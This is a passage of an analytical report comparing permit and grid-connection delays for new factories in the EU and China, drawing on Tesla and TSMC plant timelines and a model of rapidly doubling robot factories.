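In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments in every industry. A regulation applies directly, so member states wouldn't have to write it into national law first. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, cites the 2024 Draghi report on Europe's economy, which found that long and unpredictable permit procedures obstruct critical projects.

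The European Commission proposed time limits for the separate steps of an environmental assessment, including 60 days to decide whether a project needs one. The European Parliament wants to cut that to 45 days and add an overall limit of 300 days, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's report *EP prijal pozíciu k nariadeniu o urýchlení environmentálnych hodnotení*. Authorities could add up to 60 days for a large or complex project. The 300 days would not include the time the builder needs to write the environmental report.

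On 30 September 2026, national governments agreed their position on the Commission's proposal (Council of the EU, *Simplification*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects*, they would extend the Commission's time limits so that authorities can complete every step the law requires. They would also write a fixed list of strategic projects that could use faster procedures.

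The campaign groups object that the list ranges from airports to data centres and "AI factories", the EU's term for computing centres for developing AI, not plants run by robots. Parliament also wants to help data centres, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. A builder might therefore get approval faster for the computers that run its robots than for the factory that makes the robots.

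A 300-day limit would change little on paper for Germany, where seven months plus the three-month extension already comes to about 300 days. Parliament's staffing proposals could matter more. They would give countries 12 months to assess how many staff their permit offices need and publish the results.

The Commission also wanted to let countries stop opponents from raising points in court that they had not raised during the permit procedure. This would have protected builders from new objections late in the process. Parliament deleted the provision, and the governments rewrote it to comply with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to courts in environmental cases.

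Parliament adopted its position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268 and can now negotiate with the national governments. The Irish government, which chairs their meetings until the end of the year, had hoped for a deal by then. The campaign groups expect one in early 2027, according to EEB's *Weber’s EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right’s help* (2026).

The European Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act on 4 March 2026 to raise manufacturing from 14.3% of EU output in 2024 to 20% by 2035. The act would create acceleration areas for industry and simplify permits for manufacturing projects, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Much of the rest of the proposal concerns preferences for European products in public spending.

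The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The Industrial Accelerator Act* that the act would extend the permit rules of the Net-Zero Industry Act. The firm questions whether adding another fast procedure to the existing ones would make anything simpler. Paulic reports in *Industrial Accelerator Act 14 European organisations issue their recommendations* that the organisations want the faster procedure to cover more industrial projects, not just those in particular sectors or areas.

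The act would also put conditions on large foreign investments in some strategic sectors. One condition would require at least half of the people employed through the investment to be EU citizens, according to Fakti.bg's *EP to vote in December on "Made in Europe"* (2026). That condition would be meaningless for a factory without workers, so legislators would have to find another way to make sure Europeans benefited.

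The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) shows that ministers debated the act on 3 December. Le360's *Made in Europe* reported that ambassadors might agree on the governments' position on 9 December and that a committee in Parliament might vote on the 14th. The governments and Parliament would then have to negotiate a common text.

A year after the Commission proposed faster assessments, the old rules still apply, which fits Clancy's view of democratic policymaking.

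### How long businesses wait for power in the Netherlands

The Netherlands has the clearest evidence in Europe that factories wait for power. In mid-2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid companies, counted more than 11,900 businesses waiting for a new or larger connection to draw electricity. Thousands of projects waiting to feed power into the grid are on a separate list. Some businesses may have applied for more capacity than they need because they know it is scarce.

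The wait for a grid connection depends on the region. Where a local substation is full, a business may wait a few years for a new one. In parts of the country where the high-voltage lines are also full, including much of Utrecht and Gelderland, grid companies don't expect to finish the main reinforcements until around 2030 or later. A factory there can have its permits, building and machines in place and still not be allowed to run the machines.

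Since 2024, the country's energy regulator has also allowed grid companies to put some users first in the queue, including emergency services, housing, schools and projects that relieve congestion. An ordinary factory has no such priority, so its wait can grow even if it applied early.

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, offers some large customers an alternative contract that guarantees capacity for at least 85% of the hours in a year but allows interruptions in the rest. Suppose this cuts the yearly yield on a builder's capital by 15%, from 0.79 to 0.67. With a six-month lag, the one-industry model gives a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of 1.2. If the builder kept the full yield but waited longer for a connection, raising the lag to two years, the doubling time would be 1.9 years. A fast-growing builder whose machines can stop and restart easily would therefore do much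 better to accept the interruptions.

### The reordered queue in Great Britain

In Great Britain, most of the early reform concerned generators. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and runs the electricity system, had more than 700 GW of projects in its connection queue, several times what the country needed. Projects kept their places in order of application, even if they were unlikely to go ahead.

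NESO reordered the queue and announced the result in December 2025. A project kept a firm place if it was ready (for example, the developer had secured the land) and government plans called for that type of plant. NESO gave priority to 283 GW of generation and storage. It expected 132 GW of that to connect by 2030 and the rest by 2035. Most other projects lost their connection dates.

NESO could remove projects that failed its tests instead of waiting for developers to withdraw them. An authority that uses this power can shorten a queue without building new transmission lines, but the remaining projects won't connect any sooner if they all depend on the same unbuilt line.

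The situation is worse for factories. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reported that the queue of projects wanting to draw power from the transmission grid grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, mainly because of data centres. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. Projects that consume power had to show they were ready, but the limits on each type of power plant did not apply to them. In early 2026, Ofgem began work on stricter tests for these projects.

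As in Texas, the total probably overstates how much will ever connect. But a grid company still can't estimate the wait for a 60 MW factory until it knows whether the projects ahead in the queue are real.

### Ireland and Germany

Ireland's grid connection problems are concentrated among data centres in the Dublin area. Data centres used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years EirGrid, the transmission operator, did not expect to connect new ones around Dublin before 2028. In December 2025 the Irish regulator began requiring large new data centres to provide their own power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, to match what they draw from the grid. They must also eventually meet 80% of their yearly demand with new renewable power from Ireland.

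These conditions don't apply to ordinary factories, although a factory in Dublin uses the same crowded lines. Irish power plants have a separate procedure, in which developers have generally needed planning permission before they could apply for a grid connection, so a faster planning decision also brings the connection forward. A factory that relies on a new power plant nearby may have to wait for the plant to get both.

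German grid operators have received far more requests to connect batteries than they can meet. The Federal Network Agency, the regulator, reported requests for about 400 GW of large batteries in 2024 alone, and operators approved only a small part. Batteries draw power from the grid as well as feeding it back, so these requests can block capacity that a factory could use. In early 2026 the four transmission operators announced a procedure that ranks large connection requests by how ready the projects are, instead of first come, first served.

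In spring 2024 the municipal utility in Oranienburg, a town north of Berlin, stopped accepting new connections and requests for more power because demand had outgrown the capacity it received from the regional grid. The utility needed a new substation. Such a stop could affect even small businesses, while a plant in another German town might connect without trouble, so a builder would learn little about a particular site from a national average.

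### Permits for the power lines

Much of the time that factories in Europe wait for power is spent waiting for grid operators to get permits. New transmission lines in the EU take about ten years to complete, and permitting accounts for more than half of that, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026). For the highest-priority cross-border lines, EU law already limits permitting to three and a half years in most cases.

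| | Legal limit | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment in the EU | No overall limit | Just under a year on average (2012 estimate) |
| Full German emissions permit | 7 months from a complete file, plus one extension of 3 months | About 2 years from application (wind farms, early 2020s) |
| Permits for a transmission line | 3.5 years for EU priority projects | More than 5 years (all transmission lines) |

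SuedLink, a German power cable of about 700 kilometres, is a bad case of delay. German legislators declared it necessary in 2013 and expected it to run by 2022. After protests against pylons, they decided in 2015 to put it underground, so planners had to start again with new routes. Construction started in 2023, and the operators now aim to finish at the end of 2028. Even if robots had halved the five years of construction, the cable would still have taken more than twelve years from the 2013 decision.

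Nature law can delay power lines just as it delays factories. In 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court struck down an exemption for nitrogen pollution from construction work. Dutch grid companies have since had to show that nitrogen from the machines building a substation won't harm protected nature nearby. Electric construction robots would remove some of that pollution, which could help with this permit but not with objections to the route.

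Shortages of workers and equipment also lengthen the wait for a grid connection, separately from permits. Dutch grid companies lack technicians, and companies throughout Europe compete for transformers and cables. Robots could do the technicians' work, but only if the grid companies allowed it.

On 18 November 2026 the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed a directive to speed up permits for grids, renewable energy and storage, part of the European grids package that the Commission presented in December 2025. Countries would presume that new grids and renewable projects are in the overriding public interest, which would make it harder for opponents to block them, though governments could make exceptions for defence or cultural heritage. If an authority missed the deadline for some intermediate steps, countries could treat its silence as approval, according to Infobae's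 *La UE acuerda agilizar los permisos para renovables y redes eléctricas* (2026).

The deal also sets a three-month limit for handling a grid connection request, or six months in justified cases. The limit comes from a directive mainly about energy projects, so it may not cover every factory's request to draw power. Even where it applies, officials can meet the deadline when the grid has no capacity for the new connection.

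*EU reaches provisional deal to speed permits for renewable energy projects* (2026) reports that both sides still have to approve the directive formally, and that countries would then have 18 months to write it into national law. If they approve it in early 2027, some countries may not apply it until the second half of 2028. The Irish energy minister called it only the first half of the package, according to pv magazine's *EU reaches provisional deal to accelerate renewable energy permitting* (2026). Faster permits would still leave a great deal to build, since the Commission estimates that Europe's electricity grids need €1.2 trillion of investment by 2040.

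### The permit or the wire

The main obstacle can be the permit or the grid connection, depending on where the factory is built. In parts of the Netherlands where the grid is congested, it is the connection, and faster permits for the factory would usually save no time. At a closed German steelworks that already has a large grid connection, the permit would matter far more, and starting construction early could save most of a year.

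A builder who could choose among all 27 EU countries would look first for sites like the steelworks. The number of such sites is limited, and data centre developers want them too. As they run out, more and more of the builder's factories would need new power lines.

If a new power line takes ten years and permits take six of them, halving the permit time would save three years, while robots that built and equipped the line in half the time would save at most two. Europe's grid delays are therefore partly permit delays, but unlike with the factory's own permits, the factory's owner can't prepare the application or influence how fast the grid company responds to officials.

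The owner can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a power plant. But a gas plant that supplies 60 MW of electricity burns enough fuel to need its own permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive, and in Germany it would go through the full procedure. Solar panels and batteries have no such emissions, and under the November deal, authorities would have only three months to approve solar equipment and the batteries installed with it. A factory that averaged 60 MW might need several hundred megawatts of panels, spread over several square kilometres, and even more in a northern winter. The owner would save years of waiting for a connection but would need much more land, and the council would have to approve that use of the land too.

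Governments could also get power lines built faster if they made it a high enough priority, as Germany did with its liquefied-gas terminals in 2022. So far they have treated grid delays as a problem for industry and the climate, and have responded with a directive that countries have until 2028 to apply.

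## Approvals and grid connection in China

A private company in China can get permission to start building a factory within days of buying the land, if local officials want the factory there. Approvals used to take much longer. In 2019 the housing ministry said that construction projects took more than 200 working days on average to approve, or over nine months, according to Xinhua's *China makes steady progress in streamlining construction project approval* (2019). In some places approval could take more than 1,000 days, according to The Daily Star's *China to speed up construction project approvals in push for growth*.

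Governments have since set shorter limits. In 2019 China's State Council, the national cabinet, called for a maximum of 120 working days, mainly for housing and urban infrastructure. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2021) aimed for 100 working days for a general project. Wugang, a small city in Henan province, promised in its *Measures for the Commitment System for Business Investment Projects* (2022) to keep approvals before construction under 40 working days. These figures are targets, and the governments that set them also report whether they were met.

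### The steps for a private factory

The state owns all urban land in China, so a factory owner buys from the local government the right to use a plot for up to 50 years. In *Real Estate 2026*, lawyers Zhang, Tian and Ying (2026) divide the approvals into four phases. The builder first files the project and gets a land-planning permit. Officials then examine the design, issue a construction permit and check the finished building.

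For most private factories, filing means entering the project's details on a government website, and officials don't have to approve the project. Projects in some industries, such as oil refining, do need approval. The land sale gives officials more control, because they decide which plots to sell, when, and on what conditions. They must advertise a plot for at least 20 days and usually take bids for at least 10 more.

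The environmental assessment must be complete before construction starts. A plant with significant effects needs a full report, one with mild effects needs a short form, and one with the smallest effects only needs to register.

In the energy-use review, which has no close American equivalent, officials examine how much energy a project will use and how efficiently. Since September 2025 they have also had to evaluate its carbon emissions. A builder may not start construction until the project passes, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025).

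Higher levels of government review plants that use more energy. Running at a constant 60 MW, the imaginary robot-parts plant would use about 526 million kilowatt-hours a year, which Chinese rules count as equivalent to about 65,000 tonnes of coal. Under Zhejiang province's draft *Measures for Energy Review and Carbon Evaluation*, counties review most projects that use between 1,000 and 5,000 tonnes, cities review those that use up to 50,000 tonnes, and the province reviews larger ones. In certain sectors, projects of 500,000 tonnes or more go to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency. The owner could keep the review at the city level by limiting the plant to about 45 MW, if it used no other energy.

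| Step | Legal time limit |
|---|---|
| Project filing | None, because registration is enough |
| Project approval, in listed industries | 20 working days, plus up to 40 |
| Land sale | At least 20 days' notice and usually 10 days of bidding |
| Environmental assessment | 60 days for a full report, 30 for a short form |
| Energy-use review | 20 working days, plus up to 10 |
| Construction permit | 7 days |
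| Fire inspection, for higher-risk buildings | 15 days |
| Pollution permit, before production | 20 or 30 days, longer with a site visit |

Officials' time limits start when they accept the application, and the limit for energy reviews excludes the time outside experts take. As in Germany, a builder can spend months on studies before these limits start.

Published approval times can leave out whole reviews. A 2018 chart from Nanjing's construction commission gives 47 working days for the four phases of a publicly funded project, excluding the environmental and energy reviews. The builder could do those reviews alongside the earlier steps but had to finish them before getting the construction permit.

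Builders can also prepare the site while they wait. Under Shaanxi province's *Measures for Energy Review and Carbon Evaluation* (2025), levelling the ground, building temporary roads and bringing in water and electricity don't count as starting construction. For most projects, construction starts when crews break ground for permanent works, which is roughly where it starts under the American air-permit rules that EPA wants to loosen.

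The best independent evidence on actual waits, a World Bank (2025) survey of Chinese firms, suggests that construction-related permits usually come quickly but occasionally take very long. Of the 139 firms that said how long a permit had taken, half had waited 10 days or less, and 26 had waited more than a month, including four that had waited a year or longer. Another 12 firms were still waiting. These are raw counts for firms of all sizes, and each answer covers one permit, so they don't show how long a large factory waits for all its approvals.

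### How cities shorten the wait

Chinese cities have shortened the wait for approval largely by changing when they review a project. In Nanjing, officials can sell a plot as "standard land", which means they finish the assessments that any factory there would need, bring roads and utilities to the boundary, and complete the reviews for the construction permit before the sale closes. Under the Nanjing planning bureau's *Opinions on Selling Industrial "Standard Land"* (2019), the district or park decides with the intended user whether to sell a plot this way, so officials may have a particular buyer in mind before the public sale begins.

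Other cities promise that builders can start work as soon as they get the land. A draft guide from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area gives officials 10 working days after the land sale to issue the construction permit. The builder prepares drawings while the land is still on offer, and the existing approval procedure stays the same. In Nanyang, another city in Henan, the *Trial Plan for Starting Work on Getting the Land* gives departments up to 10 working days for a preliminary review, then two working days after the land contract to issue the permits. At that point the builder can begin only the underground part.

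Some governments postpone checks instead. Wugang describes its reform as a change from approving before building to building before inspecting. The owner promises in writing to meet the standards, and officials check during and after construction. This saves time if the plant complies, but if it doesn't, the owner may have to alter a finished building.

Some projects can skip certain checks. Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, exempts six types of project, including simple low-risk ones, from design review under its plan *Start on Land Delivery, Produce on Completion*. Chongqing's *Measures for Regional Energy Review* (2024) let officials review the energy use of a whole industrial park. Under the national rules then in force, most projects in such a park could give a written promise instead of having their own full review, but those large enough for provincial review could not. The imaginary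 plant would probably have been too big to benefit.

Many cities also assign officials to help firms with their paperwork. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who study how to standardise these reforms, treat this service as one part of a package that also includes standard land and written promises. The service does not remove any checks. A builder with capable AI could write its own applications, so it would benefit mainly from having an official who can press a slow department to act.

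| Method | What happens to the check |
|---|---|
| Assess a whole park in advance | One review replaces part of many later ones |
| Sell standard land | Officials check before the sale |
| Issue permits when the land changes hands | Officials do most of the checking before the sale |
| Accept a written promise | Officials check during or after construction |
| Exempt simple projects from design review | The check disappears |
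| Assign an official to the project | The check stays the same |

Moving a check earlier can help a fast-growing builder almost as much as removing it, because the builder then waits before paying for land or machines. In the hypothetical case from the start, if approvals took 40 working days after the land sale and construction took another 12 months, the plant would open in about month 14 instead of month 42. This assumes that power is ready by then and excludes the preparations before the sale.

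### Connecting a factory to the grid

Chinese officials often say that power should be ready before a project needs it. In June 2025 the National Energy Administration, which regulates the sector, announced that simpler connection services now covered nearly all small businesses and larger industrial customers. According to Guo (2025), a Xinhua report on electricity services, these had saved customers more than 300 billion yuan over five years. Small customers pay nothing for the connection and need no separate approval. Larger customers, such as a 60 MW factory, get a shorter procedure but still have to build their own substation.

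In Shanghai, the utility's own steps may take no more than 22 working days for a high-voltage customer with one supply line and 32 for a customer with two, according to a task list from the city's economy and information commission. If the utility can't meet the limit because the grid needs upgrading, it must report the case to the regulator, so the limits work best where the grid already has spare capacity.

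Utilities try to create that room in advance. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of the country's network, has built lines up to the edge of factory plots in every provincial-level industrial park in Jiangsu, according to People's Daily Online's report on State Grid Jiangsu. The company also uses AI to draft supply plans in seconds instead of hours or days, and claims that these plans agree with expert judgement 99.5% of the time. In Guyuan, a city in the north-west, State Grid started planning in 2025 for the government's priority projects of 2026, according to ChinaNews' *State Grid Guyuan Power Supply Company Provides Full-Lifecycle Power Support* (2025).

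A new factory in some Shanghai parks could still have to wait for power. In 2025 the city told its utility to speed up work in parks that were short of capacity or had nowhere to put switching stations, and told local officials to find the land. The same order, *Notice on Further Improving the Direct Power-Connection Service* (2025), also makes it hard to build a large factory without officials noticing. The utility must report every month on industrial firms that ask for 500 kilovolt-amperes or more of new supply, and officials must find out what the power is for. The imaginary plant would need about 120 times the reporting threshold.

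In the World Bank survey, 255 Chinese firms reported how long they had waited for electricity. The median wait was two days, nine in ten firms had power within a week, and the longest wait was 90 days. Most of these connections were probably small, so the survey is good evidence that an ordinary firm gets power quickly but provides little evidence about a factory that needs its own substation.

### What the World Bank figures are worth

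Many claims about fast approvals in China go back to *Doing Business*, a World Bank report whose 2020 edition ranked China 31st out of 190 economies. The bank's *Economy Profile of China* (2020) gives 111 days for the formalities of building a warehouse and 32 days for those of connecting one to the grid.

The World Bank (2021) discontinued its *Doing Business* report after outside lawyers investigated irregularities in the data. The lawyers found that senior managers had pressed staff to improve China's score in the 2018 edition while the bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Staff raised China from 85th to 78th place. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role (Devex, *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*).

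World Bank staff changed China's figures on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, according to press reports quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The overall ranking for 2018 is therefore unreliable, but the investigation gives no direct reason to reject the permit and electricity times in the 2020 edition.

Those times are a poor guide for other reasons. Local experts estimated them for a hypothetical warehouse in Beijing or Shanghai with a connection of 140 kilovolt-amperes, less than a four-hundredth of what the imaginary factory needs. Chinese cities also knew what was being tested, and a city can speed up approvals for simple warehouses without doing much for a foundry. In 2021 Shanghai had a separate procedure for low-risk private industrial projects, which it set out in a plan for improving the city's performance in benchmarks.

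The successor, Business Ready, relies less on hypothetical cases. It scores economies on their regulations, public services and how easily firms deal with both in practice. The data come from expert questionnaires and interviews with firms. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies but not mainland China. The bank planned to include more than 160 by the end of 2026. The Chinese firm survey contributes data to Business Ready, and Sang says in a Xinhua report on the survey that such surveys make up about 27% of the total assessment.

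State media have already presented the survey as a success. Xinhua's *Shanghai's World Bank survey success reflects China's reform resolve* (2025) reports that China reached the top global level on 12 of 59 indicators, including access to electricity. But large customers can face long waits even in a country with a high score. The United States scores 88 out of 100 for utility services in *Business Ready 2025*, yet some American data centres face waits of up to seven years for a grid connection. A high score for China would therefore not show how long a 60 MW factory waits there.

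### How fast China builds power lines

Construction figures are better evidence than rankings that China can supply new factories with power. The country used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about twice its 2015 total and more than twice that of the United States, according to a Huanqiu commentary. It had 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over very long distances, and could move 370 GW between provinces and regions. Grid companies invested 639.5 billion yuan (roughly $90 billion) that year, according to official figures reported by the credit-rating agency Dagong.

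China's generating capacity reached about 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, about 540 GW more than a year earlier. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, and electricity use grew by just 5%. Even so, China added about as much capacity in four months as the total US generation and storage that Berkeley Lab counted with a draft or signed connection agreement.

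China also builds long power lines quickly. Construction of a line of about 2,260 kilometres from Hami, in the north-western region of Xinjiang, to Chongqing began in August 2023, and the line started carrying power in June 2025. Germany's SuedLink, which is less than a third as long but runs underground, should take about five years to build. The two countries differ more in how long they take before construction starts. Planners had put the Hami line in China's national plan for 2021 to 2025, and the state-owned grid company could then build it without having to persuade private landowners.

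Electricity use that doubles in ten years still grows far more slowly than factories that double every year. If robot factories used 1% of China's electricity and doubled annually, in less than seven years they would need as much as the country's entire present supply. State Grid would have to build several times faster than it does now, or have robots do the construction.

### Limits on energy and heavy industry

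China can block whole categories of new factories by suspending their energy reviews. In August 2021 the NDRC found that energy use per unit of output had risen in nine provinces and regions. It ordered places that had missed their energy targets because of such a rise to suspend reviews of energy-intensive, polluting projects for the rest of the year, except for major national projects. That autumn, local governments also cut power to factories already running, partly because of the energy targets and partly because coal was short.

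The government has since moved from energy quotas towards limits on carbon emissions, but it has kept the power to stop reviews. A draft from Beijing's development and reform commission would let the city government suspend applications from an entire district. In some other areas, the draft would let builders give a written promise instead of going through a review, so their factories could go ahead almost at once.

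Limits on heavy industry are stricter. Since 2013 the government has banned net additions to steel and cement capacity. A company that wants a new steel furnace has to close an old one or pay another company to do so. Under the 2021 rules, it had to retire at least 1.25 tonnes of capacity for each new tonne, or 1.5 in regions with polluted air. In August 2024 the industry ministry suspended these swaps while it rewrote the rules, and its draft of October 2025 required 1.5 tonnes everywhere. Cement companies have to retire at least 1.5 tonnes for each new tonne, and 2 in some regions. Aluminium smelting capacity is capped nationally at about 45 million tonnes a year, and smelters already produce almost that much.

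At first, these limits would barely affect a builder of robot factories. Chinese mills made just under a billion tonnes of steel in 2025 and could have made more, so the builder could buy its steel. But in Binder's model, every industry has to grow together. Unless the government lifted the ceilings, a builder in China could not keep doubling its steel mills and smelters, and growth would eventually depend on imports, scrap or other materials.

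The ceilings can also apply further down the supply chain. In 2019 ministries extended similar rules to new foundries in three heavily polluted regions. To build there, the imaginary plant would have needed someone else to close casting capacity. The ministries dropped the rule in 2023.

Central inspections give local officials a personal reason to respect environmental limits. In 2016 and 2017, teams from Beijing visited every province, and the authorities disciplined more than 18,000 officials as a result. An official who approves a polluting plant may therefore be disciplined for it years later. The threat doesn't always work, since illegal steel mills ran for years despite the capacity ban.

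In July 2025 Chinese leaders stepped up a campaign against "involution", their term for firms and local governments adding capacity and cutting prices until hardly anyone makes a profit. The campaign covers solar panels, batteries and electric cars as well as steel and cement. The government has tried to curb selling below cost, retire old plants and stop cities from luring factories with improper subsidies. In November 2025 the NDRC also warned about humanoid robots, which more than 150 companies in China were already making. A spokeswoman said the country had to prevent a flood of near-identical products.

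Binder expects competition between governments to gradually weaken rules that cause delays. Chinese cities fit that prediction well, because they compete for factories by promising ever faster permits. The campaign shows that the national government pushes back when this competition produces too many factories. The government would have less reason to push back if the machines served a military or strategic purpose, or if AI created enough demand to keep them all in use.

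### Builders whom officials want

The fast procedures are mostly limited to selected projects. Chaozhou, in Guangdong province, reserves its service for projects that fit industrial policy and that a local government or industrial park has agreed to bring in, according to its *Full-Lifecycle Service for Industrial Projects* (2025). Xinyang's *Plan for Permits for Standard Factory Buildings* (2025) requires the government and the company to first establish "mutual trust" over the investment. Both cities exclude projects that involve national security. Nansha excludes heavy polluters and any project that officials think could seriously threaten social stability.

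A city can turn away an unwelcome builder without refusing a permit. It can decline to sell the builder a plot, leave the project out of the fast procedure or let the energy review take its full time. Chinese builders have no right to land comparable to German builders' right to the main permit for a plant that meets the legal requirements.

A private group that wanted to multiply its factories in China would therefore grow fastest while local governments saw it as a source of output and tax revenue, as Shanghai did with Tesla. It would also have to tell them much about its plans, often before it owned any land. If national leaders came to see the group as a rival, they could stop land sales, energy reviews and new power connections across the country, and the local officials who had sped up its first factories would have strong reasons to obey.

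## What separated fast factories from slow ones

Tesla delivered its first Shanghai-built cars within 12 months of breaking ground. It took 25 months at Grünheide, near Berlin, and about 20 in Austin, Texas. Tesla built all three factories within four years, mostly to make the same two models, so differences in technology and management explain less of the gap than they would between rival firms. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has also built similar plants under different rules in Taiwan, Japan and the United States.

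The table counts Tesla's first deliveries and TSMC's first volume production as first output.

| Plant | Announced | Land | Works began | First output | Months before works | Months of works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | July 2018 | October 2018 | January 2019 | December 2019 | 6 | 12 |
| Tesla, Grünheide | November 2019 | January 2020 | February 2020 | March 2022 | 3 | 25 |
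| Tesla, Austin | July 2020 | July 2020 | August 2020 | April 2022 | About 1 | 20 |
| TSMC, Tainan (Taiwan) | Before 2018 | Leased in a public science park | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | Not comparable | About 28 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto (Japan) | November 2021 | In an industrial park | April 2022 | December 2024 | 5 | 32 |
| TSMC, Arizona | May 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 11 | About 43 |

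Tesla started work on its factory in Grünheide, Germany, sooner after announcing it than it did in Shanghai. The delay in Grünheide came later, during the almost 25 months when Tesla was building while still applying for its main permit. When the permit arrived, only two weeks of purely physical work remained. In Shanghai, some approvals also arrived during construction, but Tesla had a much shorter wait for them.

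### What the 168 days in Shanghai measured

The power project for Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 working days from the formal application until current first flowed on 17 October 2019, according to *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* (Zhang, 2019). Many accounts of Chinese speed mistakenly give 168 days as the time Tesla took to build the factory. Caixin Global (2021) used the figure this way in a photo caption, and Binder made it his benchmark for fast construction in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

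The meaning of the 168-working-day figure had already shifted within weeks. The line under the headline of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) gives it as the time from permits to a finished plant, but the article itself says it is the time from permits to a power connection.

Counting back through China's 2019 working calendar puts the application in mid-February, five weeks after Tesla broke ground. This is consistent with an earlier forecast. Teslarati's *Tesla Gigafactory 3 substation on track for activation by end of September* gave a maximum of 159 days for the project if it finished that month. The power came on nine working days after the month ended, for a total of 168.

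The grid connection for Tesla's China plant took about eight calendar months. State Grid said the project took six, according to Caixin Global's *Tesla's China Plant Is Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019). If the six months refers to the physical work, about two more went to studies, approvals and other preparation.

A lot of preparation took place before the count began. Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019) reports that Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and got the land in October. The public developer of the industrial area started work on the power project early. Its general manager told Lin (2019), in *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone*, that the early start helped the developer anticipate what each stage of construction would need.

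The factory wasn't finished on day 168 either. The first power line supplied 40,000 kilovolt-amperes, an eighth of what the full plant was designed to use. Officials had issued a certificate of acceptance on 16 September, but Ruffo (2019), in *Gigafactory 3 Receives Another Comprehensive Acceptance Certificate*, could not tell whether more inspections would follow. In late October Tesla was making cars on a trial basis and still seeking its manufacturing licence, according to Sixth Tone's *Tesla’s Shanghai Gigafactory Ready for Production*.

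Tesla (2019) gave the construction time as 10 months. Tesla (2020) reported that the plant had produced just under 1,000 saleable cars by the end of the year. Binder's main results still hold after the correction, because he allows a six-month lag for structures and half of 10 months is only five.

The grid connection probably mattered more to the opening date than the building permits did. Tesla reported starting trial production within a week of getting power. Zhang reports that the connection took about half the average time for a project of its size. At the average pace, power would have arrived around June 2020, and a largely finished factory would have stood idle for eight months. Tesla avoided this because the city and State Grid treated its factory as a priority.

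The build time for Tesla's second Shanghai factory, which makes large batteries for the grid, depends heavily on when the count starts. Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* gives nine months from land to first product, three fewer than for the car factory. But Tesla had announced the plant in April 2023 and planned to break ground by that September. It started using the area's simplified approval service that December, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024). Tesla received the construction permit on 13 May 2024 and began work ten days later, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla energy storage plant breaks ground* (2024). Production started in February 2025, 22 months after the announcement, compared with 18 months for the car factory.

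### Grünheide before the permit

Tesla chose a state-owned pine forest in Brandenburg that already had a plan for industrial use. The plan existed because the state had tried to attract a BMW factory there about twenty years earlier. Tesla could therefore apply for its main permit without waiting for the council to adopt a new plan. The state's premier set up a task force ten days after Tesla announced the factory. It met 26 times before the final permit, according to a press release from the premier's office (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik*, 2022).

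The permit procedure opened on 3 January 2020. On 13 February, officials let Tesla begin clearing trees under the early-start rule. They had granted 19 such approvals by the end of October 2021, so Tesla received permission for the factory piece by piece. Amtsblatt für Brandenburg's *Genehmigung für Errichtung und Betrieb einer Anlage* (2022) lists the approval dates.

Environmental groups twice persuaded judges to stop tree felling for Tesla's Berlin factory. In February 2020 a higher court halted the work days after it began (DW, *Berlin court stops Tesla forest clearance*, 2020). Nicola and Weiss warned that the case could delay the project by several months (*A forest stands between Elon Musk and his planned Tesla Giga Berlin*, 2020). The court rejected the groups' appeal five days later, and the felling resumed.

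In December the groups challenged permission to clear another 82.8 hectares because protected sand lizards and smooth snakes lived there. The Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2020), the local administrative court, paused the clearing while it considered the case. It then ruled for Tesla, but a higher court stopped the felling again the same day, according to DW's *Tesla site remains blocked over sleeping snakes, lizards* (2020). The final ruling protected only parts of the site, Euronews (2020) reported. Tesla also had to post €100 million in security before it could use two of its approvals, according to JURIST (2020). Neither the court orders nor the security requirement stopped construction on the whole site for long.

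Conflict over water lasted longer. Part of the site lies in a drinking-water protection zone, and residents feared that the factory would deplete or pollute the groundwater. Tesla redesigned parts of the plant to use less water and then added a battery factory. DW's *Tesla applies for battery factory at new German plant* reports that Tesla still expected to use about 1.4 million cubic metres of water a year.

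Each major change to the plans for Tesla's Grünheide factory meant more consultation. Officials displayed the documents to the public three times, and the number of objections they had to consider rose from 414 to 813. The final file ran to more than 23,700 pages, according to the state environment ministry (MLUK) in *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022). Officials granted the permit on 4 March 2022, within about three months of receiving Tesla's last documents in December 2021, but the whole procedure took 26 months.

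The company and the officials both contributed to the delay. A settled design would have required fewer consultations, but officials would still have had to consult the public and 15 authorities.

### How long the finished plant waited

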